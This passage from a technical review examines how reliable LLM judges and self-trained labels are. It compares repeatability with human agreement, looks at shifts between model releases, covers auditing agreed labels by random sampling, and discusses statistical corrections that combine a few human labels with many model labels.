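The human preferences did affect training in one way, however, because the researchers used them to remove every pair on which all eight of the model's initial judgments were right. This left 12,098 pairs for Qwen3-8B. A developer without human labels could remove all the unanimous pairs, but couldn't pick out the ones the model had judged correctly. The accuracy figures also cover pairs used in training, so they may not apply to new pairs, although the model can't have memorised the human answers because it never trained on them. The paper also doesn't compare pairs whose labels stayed the same with pairs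 whose labels changed, which would test directly whether stable labels are more likely to be correct.

The rule makes early errors hard to remove. Suppose all of a pair's past labels are A, so their average is +1. If the current votes split 6–2 for B, their average is −0.5, the sum is +0.5, and the label is still A, as it would be with a 7–1 split. An 8–0 vote for B brings the sum to zero, so the pair gets no label that time. That zero lowers the average of past labels, and only then can another lopsided vote for B change the label. Meanwhile, training rewards judgments for A and penalises judgments for B, which makes lopsided votes for B less likely.

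Because the rule uses past labels, it also keeps a few wrong votes from changing a correct label. Removing past labels from the rule lowered Qwen3-8B's average on five benchmarks from 73.5 to 70.4, more than removing any other component did.

The researchers also retrained the model without the pairs whose labels contradicted the human preference, which made up about 9.5% of the data in the later stages. The benchmark average fell only from 73.5 to 73.3. The wrong labels therefore did little measurable harm, and the researchers would not have detected them from benchmark scores alone.

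One of the five benchmarks uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B chose the reply the user preferred.

| Training | Match with users' choices |
|---|---|
| None | 63.8% |
| Human preference labels | 65.4% |
| Current majority vote | 65.0% |
| Current votes plus past labels | 64.8% |
| Full method | 67.7% |

On this benchmark, the label rule alone did no better than a majority vote. The full method also gives a small bonus to critiques that resemble the model's other critiques of the same pair, and most of the gain appeared only with that bonus. With Llama-3.1-8B, the full method scored 54.3%, compared with 55.3% for training on human labels.

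### Judges that repeat themselves

Most studies that measure both a model's stability and its agreement with people ask one version to judge the same items several times. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each, and compared the scores with those of nine people. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve models on 977 Portuguese exam essays. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a model mark passages in AI-generated stories for African communities. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer.

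| Judge and task | Agreement with itself | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, short answers | Same score all three times on 97.3% of answers | Correlation of 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, short answers | Same score all three times on 92.3% of answers | Correlation of 0.34 |
| Twelve models, essays | Reliability of at least 0.80 with one or two runs | Correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 |
| One model, Hausa stories | F1 score of 0.82 | F1 score of 0.08 |
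| Gemma-3-1B, matching answers | Correlation of 0.89 between repeats | 55% accuracy |
| Gemma-4-26B, matching answers | Correlation of 0.88 between repeats | 95% accuracy |

The two Gemma models make the clearest comparison. They are equally repeatable, so a developer could not have used repeatability alone to tell which was more accurate. One is nearly perfect, and the other is barely better than chance, which was 50% because half of the answers in that test were correct.

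In Tiwari's data, the more repeatable judge was less accurate, missing the average human score by 28 points compared with 19 for the other. The two judges' scores also correlated more strongly with each other (0.53) than with people's scores, which suggests the judges shared some scoring tendencies that people did not. The people's scores had an unusually high average correlation of 0.97, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap.

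The F1 score of 0.08 for Hausa counts only strict matches, but a score that gives credit for partial matches was still only 0.20. F1 combines the share of human-marked passages that the model finds with the share of its own marks that are right. The essay correlations understate the judges' ability because the human scores are noisy. On English essays scored by two trained raters, Sunkavalli found that the best judges' correlations with one rater were 0.51 to 0.69, while the second rater's correlations with that rater were 0.62 to 0.77.

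Asking the same judge again adds little information. Zhang and Martinez calculated that ten repeats provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgments on the balanced half of their test. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that increasing the number of votes from one to five raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on deliberately misleading comparisons from 46.3% to 48.2%.

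### Judges that change between releases

Comparisons between releases are more relevant to version agreement, although a new commercial or open-weight release usually differs from its predecessor by much more than one round of self-training. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new releases of three models score the same research proposals. They used human reviewers' findings to separate a small set of these proposals into sound and flawed ones. The last two columns show the gap between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations.

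| Change of release | Kendall's tau between releases | Gap, old release | Gap, new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.61 | 1.88 | 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 3.92 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

In both the Qwen and Gemma families, the old and new releases disagreed on many rankings, at least partly because the new release was better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. The Mistral releases disagreed because the new one had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals, giving 93% of them the same score. A developer who saw only the disagreement could not tell whether the new release had improved or gotten worse.

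Agreement can also look high or low depending on the measure. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Sunkavalli found that the average essay score fell by 133 points out of 1,000, while the correlation with human scores hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.53. The two releases would disagree about many individual scores even though they ranked essays about equally well. Conversely, releases that use only two scores will often match by chance. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports that twenty models reviewing scientific papers gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72.

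### Auditing the labels on which versions agree

A developer can measure agreed-label precision directly with a random sample. The steps are simple:

1. List every item on which the two versions agree, and draw a sample at random.
2. Have people label the sampled items without seeing the model's label, which could influence them.
3. Count how often the human label differs from the agreed one.

Suppose people find 20 errors in 200 agreed items. The estimated error rate is 10%, so the precision of agreed labels is about 90%. The 95% Wilson interval for the error rate, a standard range for proportions which Yang and colleagues also use, runs from about 6.6% to 14.9%. With 80 errors in 800 items, it narrows to 8.1–12.3%.

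Estimating error overlap also requires a sample of disagreements. Suppose there are 10,000 items with two possible labels, and the versions agree on 9,000. If 10% of the agreed labels are wrong, the versions share about 900 errors. If people then check 100 of the 1,000 disagreements and side with the later version on 60, the later version is wrong on about 400 of the 1,000. Its errors total about 1,300, and the earlier version shares 900 of them, or 69%. With the uncertainty in the sample of agreements alone, the overlap could be anywhere from about 60% to 77%.

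Having people review only the items on which the versions disagree is an efficient way to repair labels, because each disagreement certainly contains an error. But it cannot reveal a stable error, since the versions agree on it. In the example, people could correct all 1,000 disagreements and still leave 900 wrong labels in the data. They would see the same disagreements whether the versions shared 90 errors or 2,700.

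*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models follow research-integrity rules. Its two model judges agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. The researchers chose 1,000 responses for human review, 200 for each type of prompt, regardless of whether the judges agreed. The judges must therefore have agreed on most of the reviewed responses, so the review could expose errors that both judges made.

A precision estimate from one model version may not apply to the next. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) used three model judges to decide whether successive versions of software-writing agents had solved their tasks. The researchers measured each judge's error rates on one agent version and used them to correct its verdicts on the next. The correction made the comparison worse in 59 of 60 cases, partly because it divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for good and bad work. The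 median difference was 0.19 to 0.38, depending on the judge, so dividing by it multiplied any mistake in the error rates by about three to five.

A fixed set of human-labelled items, called an anchor set, can show whether the judge has changed, because any change in scores on the same items must come from the judge. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends choosing the set before monitoring begins and keeping it out of all other calibration. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes between releases, but the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100. An anchor set cannot replace fresh samples, because a self-trained model keeps writing new answers that may differ from the old ones.

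### A check before self-training begins

In *ExiST*, Rahman, Kumar and Maass (2026) use labelled data to decide whether to start self-training. Three networks first train to outline organs in abdominal scans, using the same few labelled scans but different random starting points. As in tri-training, two of them then label the unlabelled scans for a new network, which learns only from the labels they agree on. *ExiST* requires these labels to have at least 90% confidence.

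Before training on these labels, the developer runs the same procedure on separate scans with known labels and applies two tests. For CT scans, at least 85% of the accepted organ labels must be correct. There must also be at least 1.5 useful labels for every harmful one. A label is useful if it is right where the third network is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true.

The second test matters because a network may learn nothing new from accurate labels. On Synapse, a set of CT scans, at least 97% of the accepted organ labels were correct for each of the three possible pairs of networks. But the ratio of useful to harmful labels was 0.77 for the first pair, compared with 7.09 and 10.04 for the others. Rahman and colleagues trained a network on the first pair's labels even though those labels had failed the test, and it was the weakest of the three new networks. Its Dice score, which measures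 how well two outlines overlap, was 76.72, compared with 76.94 and 77.73 for the others.

These differences are small, and the check on Synapse used only four labelled scans. Networks without self-training averaged 74.23, so the labels that failed may still have helped. On AMOS, another set of scans, labels from a single gradually updated network had a higher ratio (3.76) than the agreed labels (2.21), but improved gallbladder outlines much less.

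A gate can also reject too many labels. With an earlier setting, the gate discarded all gallbladder labels on Synapse, and the average Dice score across all organs was 73.67 instead of 77.13.

The precision test also cannot detect an organ that both networks miss, because they label it as background and leave no organ labels to check. Such errors can severely impair training. When Rahman and colleagues deliberately relabelled the gallbladder as background in a pilot study, the new network's Dice score for that organ fell from 36.5 to 1.0. Their method therefore also compares each organ's volume in the accepted labels with its usual volume in the labelled scans. If the accepted volume is less than a quarter of the usual volume, training no longer treats the background labels as proof that the organ is absent.

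### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

People can label only a small share of the data, but some methods use those labels to correct statistics computed from all of it. In prediction-powered inference, one of the methods that Zhang and Martinez discuss, the correction for a simple rate is

corrected rate = model's rate on all items + (people's rate − model's rate on the sample)

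Suppose a model rates 80% of 10,000 replies as acceptable. On a random sample of them, the model accepts 78% and people accept 70%. The model's rate on the sample is 8 percentage points higher than people's, so the corrected rate for all the replies is 72%. This correction works even if the model's errors are all related, because it relies on random sampling rather than assumptions about the errors. If the developer had sampled only easy replies, the correction would be wrong.

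Such corrections do not show which labels are wrong. Zhang and Martinez gave their statistical model the true labels for 10% of the items. For judges that accepted correct answers more often than incorrect ones, the average error in the estimated share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. But the model became slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones among the remaining items. The drop in error is also somewhat exaggerated, because the labelled items had nearly the same share of correct answers as the full set, which a random sample would not guarantee.

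The same study shows the risk of using no human labels. A standard method based on Dawid and Skene's work treated the ten repeated judgments as independent and underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. Allowing for correlation among the repeated judgments made the method's 95% intervals much more reliable, but its intervals for how often a judge accepts wrong answers were about 50 percentage points wide on the balanced half of the test.

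In essay scoring, too, a judge's average score can be accurate while many of its individual decisions are wrong. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct the average score of one very harsh judge. Before the correction, the judge failed 56% of all essays that should have passed according to their human scores. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 10% of all essays and wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

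Combining scores from several models can make accuracy estimates based on a few labels more precise. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) groups items by the pattern of scores that several classifiers give them, and uses the labelled items to work out which class each group represents. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled items, the method estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average. This was 5.6 times as precise as using the 20 labels alone, but the advantage fell to 1.6 times with 100 labels.

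Shanmugam and colleagues compared classifiers that differed in design or training, so their result may not apply to successive versions of one model that share inherited labels. If 10% of those labels are wrong, a sample of 20 will contain about two errors, too few for the method to detect that its groups reflect the inherited labels instead of the true ones.

### Human judgments as a standard

When a model and a person disagree, the person may be wrong. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025), a Llama model labelled 1,000 texts twice with almost perfect agreement, but its labels agreed much less with those from online workers. The researchers suggest that the workers' labels were noisy. The same pattern would appear if the model had repeated its own mistakes, so running it again could not show whose labels were wrong.

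When model and human labels disagree, a blind review of both sets can show which are correct. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers checked passages that models or people had marked as errors or propaganda, without knowing who had marked them. They judged 49.5% of the models' annotations and 45.3% of the people's to be correct. The models' correct annotations overlapped with the people's by only 24%, so an audit that counted every mismatch as a model error would have rejected many correct labels.

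Some tasks have no single right label. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) gives the example of evaluative language, where several readings of a passage may be reasonable. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had classified texts, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the seven studies where people agreed more, their average agreement was 0.61, and all but one of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, people's average agreement was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A model's low agreement with people may therefore be due more to the task than to the model.

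*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites a human agreement rate of 66% on Chatbot Arena. If that rate applies to the Chatbot Arena pairs in the *ConsistRM* test, the test's match rate of 67.7% is about as high as the agreement between two people, and some of the mismatches are not errors.

Human labels can be reliable on average even when individual labels are not. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people scored legal reasoning, and their chance-corrected agreement on exact scores was only 0.09 to 0.14. Yet all of them ranked the three experimental settings in the same order. An audit on such a task could support a comparison between two versions of a model, but not a claim that any particular label is wrong.

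Random human mistakes usually make a good model look worse than it is. Suppose 5% of agreed labels are wrong and each item has two possible labels. If reviewers make unrelated mistakes on 8% of items, they will contradict about 12% of the agreed labels. Having several people label each item and resolve their differences reduces this problem.

Biases that people and models share make an audit understate the error rate. Tiwari points to earlier research showing that both can respond to features unrelated to the quality of an answer. If 20% of the labels that model versions agree on are wrong, but reviewers make the same mistake on half of those, the measured error rate will be 10%. Adding more reviewers with the same bias would make that estimate more precise but no more accurate.
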